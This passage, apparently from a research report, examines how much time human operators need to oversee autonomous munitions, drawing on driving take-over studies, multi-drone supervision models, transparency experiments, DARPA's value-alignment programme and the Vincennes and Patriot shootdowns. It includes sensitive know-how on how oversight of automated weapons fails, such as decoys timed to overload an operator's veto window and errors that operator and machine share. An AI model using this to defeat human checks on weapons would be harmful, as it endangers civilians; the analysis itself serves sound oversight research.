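Speed took longest to judge because people infer it from changes in position, so they have to find a car before they can follow it. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Participants first divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, then looked mostly at the road.

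The experiment also made speeds hard to judge. No car's speed differed from that of the participant's own car by more than 2.5 metres per second, and some differed by half that. A car with the smaller difference moved only about a metre relative to the viewer in a one-second clip, compared with 25 metres in 20 seconds. People would probably notice a car closing at high speed much sooner, so the 20-second figure does not apply to judging movement in general.

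Participants who thought they had enough time were not clearly more accurate than the others. This is a reason not to set the required decision window by asking operators whether it feels long enough.

Lu and colleagues think their times may be too short for real driving, because the participants were not distracted and knew what they would have to reproduce. But a real driver can often ignore a car far behind, while the participants had to remember every car, and while filling in the plan they may have forgotten some of what they had understood.

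If the munition's operator built a picture at the same rate, 14 seconds would be enough to locate the vehicles around the target, but perhaps not to judge how they were moving. The operator might see the tow truck without realising it was about to stop beside the tank.

### How much time to add

Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. In a review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues report that some studies found drivers still had poor situation awareness with that much time. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for autonomous lethal attacks is at the bottom of that range.

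Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long this particular driver will take to respond, then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left another 6.00 seconds on average. About 70% of the budget came after the driver's first action. A driver can use those seconds to brake a little, look again and then steer. But a weapon operator's first action may be final. If an attack can't be aborted, the operator has to finish understanding the situation before approving it, so the extra time has to come before the approval.

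Liang and colleagues report that drivers' outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then get worse, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They give no numbers for this effect. Researchers also disagree about what affects response time, which makes it difficult to predict for an individual. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly when there was surrounding traffic, while the analysis of 51 studies found shorter response times in heavy traffic.

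*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) treats spare attention separately from situation awareness. An operator may fully understand one munition's situation but have no attention left for the next.

### One operator, several weapons

Robotics researchers use a simple formula, called *fan-out*, for the number of vehicles one person can manage:

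number of vehicles = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run by itself before it needs help, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to help it. If each drone can fly alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can manage 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10 drones. This works only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with another.

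Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time that vehicles spend waiting. A drone may wait for three reasons: the operator is working on its problem, is busy with another drone, or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They call these waits interaction, queueing and loss of situation awareness. Interaction is already part of IT, so they add only the other two, as WT:

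number of vehicles = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If queueing and lost awareness add 60 seconds in the example, the operator can manage 270 ÷ 90 + 1 = 4 drones instead of 10.

They estimated the waits in a simulator where 12 people, most with military and flying experience, each supervised four armed drones attacking enemy air defences. Each participant used one of four planning displays with different amounts of automation. With the most automated display, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

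The waits averaged 82 seconds for interaction, 35 for queueing and 264 for lost awareness. The paper does not make clear whether these are per problem or totals per session, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds. Lost awareness made up 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits reduced the estimated number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even with the veto display, which should have left operators with little to do.

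One display predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. This gave the operators who used it an extra task, and they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help.

These percentages are rough because only three people used each display. The measure of lost awareness is also questionable. The researchers relied on mouse clicks and counted an operator as unaware if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. An operator who was silently studying the problem would have looked the same as one who hadn't noticed it. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit and don't claim to predict how many drones a person could control.

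Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Performance and situation awareness were clearly worse with 16 missiles. Experiments like this have led to a rule of thumb that people do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time.

### How a queue uses up the window

The 70% rule can be much too generous when each decision has a short deadline. Suppose an operator always needs 10 seconds to judge a vehicle and has a 14-second window for each. The operator can judge one vehicle in time, but if two munitions find a match at the same moment, the operator finishes the second judgment after 20 seconds, which is 6 seconds too late.

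Matches that arrive at random sometimes come close together, even when there are few. In the table, each munition finds a match about once every five minutes, and the operator never makes a mistake or loses track and skips any match that is already too late to judge. A new match can wait at most 4 seconds before the operator starts on it.

| Munitions | Average time between matches | Operator busy | Matches the operator can't judge in time |
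|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 s | 15% of the time | 9% |
| 10 | 30 s | 28% | 17% |
| 20 | 15 s | 47% | 30% |

With 20 munitions, the operator is idle more than half the time but still misses the deadline for 30% of matches, which a test with one munition would not reveal. If the weapon fires unless vetoed, all of those attacks go ahead unreviewed. If 30% of all matches are not lawful targets, as in the earlier example, about 9 in every 100 matches end in a mistaken engagement, even though this imaginary operator is never wrong or slow.

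Real operators also need time to switch their attention. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, and couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction time. If it takes 4 seconds, a decision fills the whole 14-second window and the operator has to be free the moment the match appears, while at 5 seconds the decision always comes too late.

Queueing does much less harm if the munitions can circle until someone approves. With the 277-second window from the earlier example, the operator could judge 27 vehicles that all appeared at once. If the munitions cannot circle, the commander can have fewer of them search at once or add operators. Neither helps much if the enemy can make the matches occur at the same time, for example by uncovering a row of decoys.

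### From the road to the weapon screen

Decoys are one reason to be careful about applying driving times to weapons. Lu and colleagues' participants could safely assume that every car on the screen was a car. A driver on an actual road can see it directly and knows the goal, which is to avoid hitting anything, and most other drivers share that goal. The munition's operator looks at a picture or symbols that may be out of date, mislabelled or missing, and the enemy may be trying to make them misleading.

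Other differences should make weapon operators faster. They can train repeatedly for the same task, and drivers improved by a second after only one take-over. Operators are supposed to be watching the screen, while many of the drivers were reading or playing games. Pressing a key is also quicker than putting down a phone and moving a foot to the brake. Operators may respond sooner than drivers but need longer to understand the situation.

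Zhang and colleagues warn that driving simulators may correctly show what makes people faster or slower without giving the right number of seconds for a real road. The difference between driving and operating a weapon from a screen is larger, so it is not reasonable to copy 2.72, 7 or 20 seconds into a weapon's specification. But weapon operators, like drivers, can probably press a button before they understand the scene, and they probably find objects before they can judge how those objects move.

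Military simulators avoid some of these problems. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one in which a single operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles while protecting an asset from several enemies at once. But a realistic display isn't enough if the test covers only how well people manage the workload. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drones set out with targets already assigned, and the measured waits depended on how quickly operators noticed and solved problems with the plan. Checking whether a target was genuine would have taken more time. If the munition's operator needed 12 seconds to take in the positions of everything on the screen, they would have 2 seconds left to check whether the display was accurate.

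## Experiments on whether operator and machine share a picture

The operator also has to know what the munition is doing, and finding out uses up some of the same 14 seconds. An operator who already knows how it behaves should need less time. Experiments mostly support this when the machine is right, but there is much less evidence that understanding the machine better helps people catch its mistakes.

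### Four things to agree on

Cognitive alignment has four parts that researchers can test separately: whether the operator's beliefs match the machine on the facts, the mission's goal and limits, who does what, and what the machine will do next. One part can fail while the others hold. For example, an operator may correctly expect the munition to dive on a vehicle in five seconds but be wrong about whether it needs approval first.

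A *mental model* is a simplified picture, kept in long-term memory, that a person uses to explain and predict how something works. In 1993 Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that a team does better when its members have similar models of the task and of each other's roles, because they can then predict what the others need. Mathieu and colleagues tested this in 2000 with 56 pairs of students who flew missions in a combat flight simulator. Pairs with more similar models worked together better and had more successful missions.

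*Common ground*, a term from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, is what people in a joint activity can take for granted between them. It includes shared training, what somebody said a minute ago, and what they can all see now. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) applies the idea to an invented air-defence case. The software would send a friendly aircraft to identify a possibly hostile one by sight, while the operator wants to keep the friendly aircraft on patrol.

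The operator may not have noticed the other aircraft, or may know that somebody has already targeted it and assume it will soon be gone. The software may also be following old tactics that call for identifying every possible threat, when the new tactics are to ignore aircraft not heading towards friendly forces. The disagreement looks the same on the screen in all three cases, but pointing out the aircraft solves only the first.

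The machine stores values, such as a vehicle's label, the boundaries of the search area and its current mode. The operator shares the machine's picture to the extent that the operator is right about these values and what follows from them. "Shared" has this narrower meaning here because a program doesn't have beliefs in the way a colleague does. For most settings, engineers can check the match in a log. Checking is harder when a label comes from a neural network, because the log gives the label and a score but usually no reason that a person could agree or disagree with.

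The software can also share the operator's picture if it keeps a record of what the operator is likely to know. Wray and colleagues propose that the software should represent its own picture, an estimate of the operator's, and what the two have in common. A munition's software could then repeat its notice of a target change if the operator had another screen open when the target changed. This design is a hypothesis that the paper doesn't test.

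### How to measure the match

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's, in which researchers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the situation. They normally compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. To measure cognitive alignment, they also have to compare the answers with the machine's representation of the situation.

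| Part | Question during the stop | Compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What is the vehicle by the barn? | The munition's label, and what the vehicle really is |
| Goal and limits | Which vehicles may it attack, and until when? | The settings somebody loaded |
| Who does what | What happens if you do nothing? | The mode it is in |
| Next action | What will it do in the next ten seconds? | What it does when the simulation resumes |

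The first row needs two comparisons because an operator can agree with the munition and be wrong about the vehicle.

Stopping the simulation tests what operators can remember with the screens off, and a good operator may not memorise what they can see at a glance. The questions can also change what they measure. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that researchers can only measure what they think to ask, and that a question may draw a person's attention to something they had not considered. An operator who has been asked what happens if they do nothing will probably check the mode next time.

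Asking people to predict the machine's next action comes closest to measuring what matters in the last seconds, but the score can be very misleading. Suppose researchers ask for a prediction every ten seconds during the munition's forty minutes over the road, or 240 predictions in all. If the munition does something other than keep searching on five of them, an operator who always answers "keep searching" scores 98% but misses all five exceptions. It is better to score those five separately, or to ask for predictions just before the munition does something unusual.

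People can also predict a machine well while misunderstanding how it works. The review of shared mental models cites the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people clear a pocket calculator many more times than necessary. Their habit works, so nothing corrects the false idea behind it. A weapon operator could likewise hold a false idea of the machine through months of ordinary missions.

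Another measure compares how the operator and the machine rank threats. A common statistic for this, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of threats and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five incoming aircraft make ten pairs. If the operator swaps the two most dangerous aircraft in the machine's ranking, the two rankings agree on the order of nine pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. Swapping the two least dangerous aircraft also gives 0.8, though only the swap at the top changes which aircraft the ship shoots at first. Kendall's τ also doesn't measure whether either ranking is right, or whether the operator and the machine ranked the aircraft for the same reasons.

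An operator and a machine that make the same decision for different reasons may disagree on the next case. Both might reject a vehicle, the operator because it is an ambulance and the munition because it is 20 metres outside the search area, but they would no longer agree if the ambulance drove into that area. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons in a study of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. Each of the 121 participants saw three AI advisers, one that matched their values only in its decision, one only in its reasons and one in both. Asked to choose an adviser, participants picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. People evidently notice the difference, at least when they have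 time to read.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

An obvious way to help an operator who doesn't know what the machine is doing is to display it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), sets out the most widely used scheme, which follows Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the machine's current goal, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcome it predicts, including the uncertainty. For the munition, level 1 could be a box around the chosen vehicle. Level 2 would add that the sensor has found tracks and a turret. Level 3 would add the expected point of impact and any other vehicle likely to be near it by then, so the operator might see the tow truck coming.

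Experimenters have tested transparent displays mainly with people who manage several uncrewed vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) reports that participants performed better with more transparent displays, without taking longer or having a higher workload.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a simpler task, in which participants choose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. They weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and correct for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommends one vehicle and is wrong about a fifth of the time, because it overlooks or miscalculates one of these corrections. The fuller display shows how the software arrived at each score. The map shows the correct figures, so a careful participant can find the error.

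*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of these experiments, in which 131 students each made 200 such choices, with 25 seconds for each. With the fuller display, they decided faster and accepted more of the correct recommendations, but did not reject more of the wrong ones. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled six of the team's experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) and found the same pattern. People with the fuller display were faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more, but they were also more inclined to agree with it and caught no more of its errors.

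For a weapon, this is the less useful half of the benefit, because the operator would approve strikes on real tanks sooner but would be no better at stopping a strike on the tractor.

The fuller display helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it also made them more willing to agree. As a result, they accepted more of the right recommendations but rejected about as many of the wrong ones as they did without the fuller display. Someone who had that display but stayed as sceptical as before should catch more errors. Training might achieve this, but these experiments didn't test it.

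Showing uncertainty helped even less. In the 2024 experiment, half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When it was somewhat confident, they caught more of its errors but also rejected more good advice, and when it was highly confident they did the reverse. Overall, they did no better than students without labels. Such labels help least when the software is highly confident but wrong, because people check its advice least when its confidence is high.

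The paper contrasts this with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft benefited from a confidence display. When confidence was low, the advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do the opposite. Munitions are unlikely to provide a signal that is so easy to use.

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments in which people could call up a fuller display explaining the machine's advice. They did so on only 39% and 43% of missions. They asked for it more often when a choice looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no better than with a fixed display. The cases that worry a commander most may look easy to the operator, so an operator who is sure that a tractor is a tank may not ask for the explanation.

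Most participants in the Australian studies were students who had practised for less than an hour, and choosing the wrong vehicle put no lives at risk. The 2024 paper notes that studies with experts, for example in nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally supported transparency too. A more serious limitation is that these experiments mostly measured decisions, not how closely the operator's picture matched the machine's. A display can improve decisions by helping people understand the software, or just by doing some of the arithmetic for them.

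### Whether explanations cost time

Gegoff and colleagues also timed the 142 students in their experiment, described earlier, on recommendations with and without extra information. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without the extra information and 17.8 seconds with it. The 3.6-second difference would use about a quarter of the munition operator's window.

Within that average, times differed widely between two displays. People took 19.9 seconds with a display that showed only the final score for each vehicle, but 15.7 seconds with one that also showed which corrections the software had made to reach that score. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster time to the second display's simple symbols. It probably also helped that participants could compare the symbols with the map, whereas to check a score alone they had to recalculate it themselves.

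Gegoff and colleagues also asked participants after each decision whether the extra information had been accurate. This is one of the few direct checks of whether people knew what the software had got wrong. Participants were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it is consistent with people checking the evidence slightly less carefully once they have an answer.

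In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a fuller display offsets the effects of a shorter time limit. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds, and used the software's advice less accurately when they had 12. The fuller display improved their accuracy at both time limits, but did not reduce the accuracy lost to the shorter one.

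People may also ignore an explanation when they are busy. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from the Dutch research institute TNO in which health-care professionals sorted simulated patients under time pressure, with too few resources for everyone. The software explained its reasoning and worked under three arrangements that gave it more or less autonomy. The professionals made little use of the explanations during the task, though afterwards they called them useful. So a designer shouldn't assume that operators read the explanations just because they say after an exercise that they liked them.

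The participants felt in control when the consequences of a choice appeared quickly, and less so when they appeared much later. A commander who sets a munition's limits forty minutes before it attacks also waits for the consequences. TNO's later work treats feeling in control as only one part of control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring subjective, normative and moral control separately, and tried this in a simulated pandemic.

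Some designs make it harder for operator and machine to stay in agreement on who does what. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) recommends letting the division of tasks change during an operation if circumstances demand it. That could relieve an operator with too many matches to judge. But with every change, the operator may not notice that the munition no longer waits for approval, and operators in real accidents have misread what their weapon was set to do.

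### Matching a machine to a person's way of deciding

Displays are meant to bring the operator's picture closer to the machine's. The US military research agency DARPA has instead tried to adjust the machine to decide as a particular person would, in a programme called In the Moment. The programme began with battlefield triage, where medics have to choose whom to treat first. DARPA (2023) says it concerns difficult decisions, where trusted people disagree and no correct answer exists.

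Participants first work through scenarios that measure how they make decisions. One attribute, merit focus, is how far someone ranks patients by their responsibility for what happened, for instance by treating a victim before the attacker. Another is how far they favour their own unit. Developers then set an algorithm to a given level of each attribute. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how developers can test this with a language model. Each answer in its scenarios is labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion, and the model has to pick the answer that fits the level it was given. According to Turek's *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), the aim is a numerical alignment score on which people could base appropriate trust.

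The latest results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, in which McVay, de Visser and colleagues analysed data from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant read decisions by algorithms that were closely matched to them, badly matched or not adjusted, and rated how far they trusted each algorithm. Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either a matched algorithm or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

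These numbers are compatible, because even a slight preference is enough to decide between two options. But a forced choice doesn't show how many people would rather have delegated to neither. In Park and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas, participants could reject all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser and in 38% when it would act on their behalf, even though one of the three matched both their decision and their reasons.

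Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran trials with the same methods in October 2025. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. Dstl's announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gives no results. DARPA's second phase began in April 2025 and extends to cybersecurity and to delegation without human supervision, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the developers.

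McVay and colleagues measured trust and willingness to delegate, so In the Moment does not address the question about the 14 seconds. They did not measure whether the medics decided faster, and they couldn't measure whether the decisions were better, because the programme chose problems without a correct answer. It would be worth testing whether a matched algorithm is also easier to predict, since the operator can ask "what would I do?" and expect the algorithm to do the same.

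In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a University of Michigan experiment, participants played a soldier searching a town for gunmen. Software recommended whether to send an armoured robot into each building first. Sending the robot was safer but took about 15 seconds. In one version, the software learned how the participant weighed safety against time and adopted the same weights. When the software started without a good estimate of those weights, adopting them increased trust but did not change the team's measured performance.

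An algorithm that shares the operator's values can still be wrong about a matter of fact, such as whether a vehicle is a tractor. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational decision to delegate has to weigh the machine's accuracy and capabilities as well as its values. A commander may rightly prefer a munition that is as cautious about civilians as they are, but this caution doesn't help if the munition detects no civilians where there are three. The danger is that operators who trust an algorithm because it shares their values will also trust it to identify what is there correctly.

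### Checking only the exception

Predicting what the machine will do can still save an operator a lot of time in the right conditions. In the earlier case of two munitions that find a match at the same moment, an operator who spends 10 seconds on each vehicle is 6 seconds too late to veto the second strike.

Now suppose the operator has been watching both stretches of road through a separate reconnaissance drone and knows the munitions' target profile well. There is a tank on the northern stretch, and the operator expects the munition there to select it. The southern stretch has only farm traffic, so the operator expects no match there. Both munitions report a match. Because the northern one is expected, the operator needs only 3 seconds to confirm that the box is around the right vehicle. The operator then spends the full 10 seconds on the unexpected southern match, sees that it is a tractor,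 and vetoes it after 13 seconds in total, with one second to spare.

The veto came in time without the operator thinking any faster, because most of the work on the northern tank was done before the window opened and the prediction showed which match needed attention. If the operator hadn't known what to expect and had started with the northern tank, the veto would have come too late to save the tractor.

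Better alignment can shorten the time a decision requires, or improve decisions made in the same time. The transparency experiments found both effects, but mainly when the recommendation was right. They support the example's 3 seconds for the tank better than its veto for the tractor, because participants got no better at rejecting bad advice. The operator in the example could veto the strike on the tractor because they had a separate view of the road and had used it beforehand. Most participants in the experiments had everything on one screen and only seconds to look at it.

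### When agreement proves nothing

The strongest argument against pursuing alignment is that oversight exists to catch the machine's mistakes, and a person who has come to share the machine's picture completely can't catch them. Without the reconnaissance drone, the operator's expectations for the southern road come from the munition's own map. If the software has labelled the tractor as a tank since it first appeared, the operator expects the munition to identify a tank, and it does. Nothing surprises the operator into checking the label, and the better the operator can predict the munition, the more easily the mistake goes unnoticed.

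How much protection a second opinion gives depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If the operator and the munition each mistake a tractor for a tank with probability *e*, the chance that both do so is

*e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Say each is wrong about 10 tractors in 100. If their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), both are wrong about 1 tractor in 100. At *r* = 0.5 it is 5.5, and if they always make the same mistakes (*r* = 1) it is 10, exactly as many as with no operator. In all three cases the operator is right about 90% of tractors, so a test of the operator alone would not reveal the difference. A test of agreement would be worse than useless here, because the crew that adds nothing would get a perfect score.

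The experiments give this objection some support. The Australian students had the correct figures on the map, yet the fuller display made them more willing to agree. Park and colleagues cite earlier findings that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion. So it isn't enough for independent information to be on the screen.

But the objection applies mainly to one of the four parts, agreement on the facts. An operator can know the munition's limits, whether it waits for approval, and what it will do in the next ten seconds without losing independence, and knowing these things leaves more time to look at the vehicle. Operator and machine should therefore be closely aligned on the task and the machine's behaviour, but have separate sources for the facts. The operator should know exactly which vehicle the munition has selected and have some way to identify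 it without relying on the munition's label.

The level of detail in an explanation also matters here. An operator who is told "Tank, 87%" has nothing to check, but one who is told "tracks and a turret" can look for them in the other picture, where there may be no turret. Ideally the operator looks at the separate picture before seeing the label, but 14 seconds is usually too short for that unless they were already watching the road when the match came.

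Testers can check whether the operator's picture is really separate from the machine's by making the munition's software mislabel targets in a simulator and counting how often the operator objects. They should also vary the cause of the error. A second drone helps if the munition's classifier wasn't trained on tractors with front loaders. It helps much less against fog, or against an inflatable tank that looks convincing from both the drone and the munition.

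## What investigations and field reports show about real decision times

Accident investigators work backwards from real mistakes, often fatal ones, whereas simulator studies use harmless mistakes planted by researchers. Sometimes investigators have recordings from the weapon system itself. They can often establish how long a crew had to decide, what data the machine had and what people believed. The best-documented cases come from air defence.

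### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, whose team had the tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system. It also contains comments by the senior officers who reviewed his work.

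The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. By then the Vincennes had been in a gun battle with Iranian boats for four minutes. The table shows the system's data beside the crew's actions, with distances in nautical miles and times in UTC.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Aircraft at 47 miles, sending code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
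| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Checked the airline timetable |
| 0649 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jammed |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and pointed a targeting radar at the aircraft |
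| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Decided to fire; two missiles left with the aircraft at 10 miles and 12,950 feet |

The aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. It stayed inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide and sent only a type of code that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. By the end, the officers running the ship's air defence believed that an F-14 was diving towards them and picking up speed.

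The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 came from a device that queries aircraft transponders. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. He thought the device was querying the moving aircraft, but it was still querying the area around the airfield, because he had to move the query area by hand and had not done so. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship. This was a failure of cognitive alignment, because the device worked as designed but the operator misunderstood what it was doing.

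The false report of a dive is harder to explain. A petty officer said over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners mistook it for the altitude, or that he might have confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they expect.

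Another possible source of the false speed is a reused track number. The system had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 early on. At 0652 an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the system never recorded it above 385. Fogarty ruled out one kind of mix-up between track numbers on the data link, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

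### How much time the captain had

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible air threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, put the "actual decision window" at less than a minute, as the aircraft came within 10 miles. By the definition used so far, the window was the full 3 minutes and 40 seconds, because Rogers already had something to decide on. Crist's estimate is probably closer to the time Rogers could give the decision, because gunboats were attacking and one of his ship's guns was out of action.

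Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commented in the US Department of Defense report that Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles. Acting by then would leave room for a second shot and keep the ship outside the range of Maverick missiles. Rogers had in effect set his deadline by working back from the latest useful intercept, as in the earlier example of the ship under missile attack.

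But the deadline depended on what weapons Rogers believed the aircraft carried, as well as on speeds and distances. According to intelligence given to the ship, an F-14 converted to drop bombs would have to come within 2 miles. At its recorded speed, the aircraft needed another 75 seconds to get from 10 miles to 2. Rogers couldn't have used all 75 seconds, because his own missiles needed time to fly, and he believed that Iranian F-14s could also fire Mavericks. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because of what he thought an F-14 could do to a ship.

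The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have read the altitude on the console in front of him in a second or two, but he didn't look because he trusted the people reporting it. The aircraft's recorded positions suggest that about 15 more seconds passed between Rogers's order and the launch, during which anyone in the room who had read the altitude could still have called out.

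The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether this would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have settled the matter, since a climbing aircraft can still attack from 9 miles away. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

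Crowe's argument defends the captain, but it also weakens the case that more seconds would prevent such mistakes. If an aircraft counts as hostile until proven otherwise, extra time helps only if the crew can get that proof. The Vincennes had no fighter overhead that could identify the aircraft by sight.

The crew tried to get proof by radio, then treated the lack of an answer as evidence of an attack, although a silent pilot could also have been busy or unaware that anyone was calling. They sent some warnings on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. They sent the others on the civilian distress frequency, addressed to an "unknown aircraft" on a certain course. Fogarty concluded that the airline pilot probably wasn't listening to that frequency while climbing and talking to two control centres, and that the wording didn't make clear which aircraft the ship meant.

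The crew could also have identified the aircraft from the timetable, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor checked it and found no such flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. Comparing the numbers of civilian and military flights would have been more informative than looking up the exact departure time. The airfield had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, while Fogarty lists eight F-14 patrols for the whole preceding week. An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was therefore probably an airliner, although the gun battle made a military flight more likely than usual, as Iranian fighters had taken off during a clash in April.

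At least one officer on the Vincennes said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Two men on the Sides also recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing them. The correct identification was therefore available on both ships with about three minutes left to decide.

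Some of the reasons it had no effect dated from weeks earlier. On the way to the Gulf, Rogers had reorganised the ship's command centre so that his air-defence adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio, while an inexperienced officer took over the usual air-defence post. Fogarty thought this made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time because of a design choice made years earlier.

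Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key, and another officer pressed a button to authorise the launch. The ship required human approval to fire, and people gave it because they misunderstood the situation. An article on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, blames the level of automation set on the ship, but this doesn't fit the investigation well.

### A British jet that looked like a missile

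Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot at 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve an engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto one.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces both mistakes to how the US Army had come to use the automatic mode. The logic of that mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls warning the Army about this in 1992. He therefore has some stake in having been right, but he also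 led the Army's later study of what went wrong.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the battery itself seemed to be the target. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer, and fired, killing both men aboard.

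The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says that the crew had about one minute to decide. Other accounts suggest much less time. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, for example, writes that, from the crew's perspective, the object would hit their radar "within seconds". The group was arguing that the crew's mistake was nothing like Iran's shootdown of an airliner in 2020, so it had a reason to stress how little time the crew had. The British board of inquiry had witness statements and the jet's data recorder, so its figure of one minute is more reliable, though the crew may still have felt that they had only seconds.

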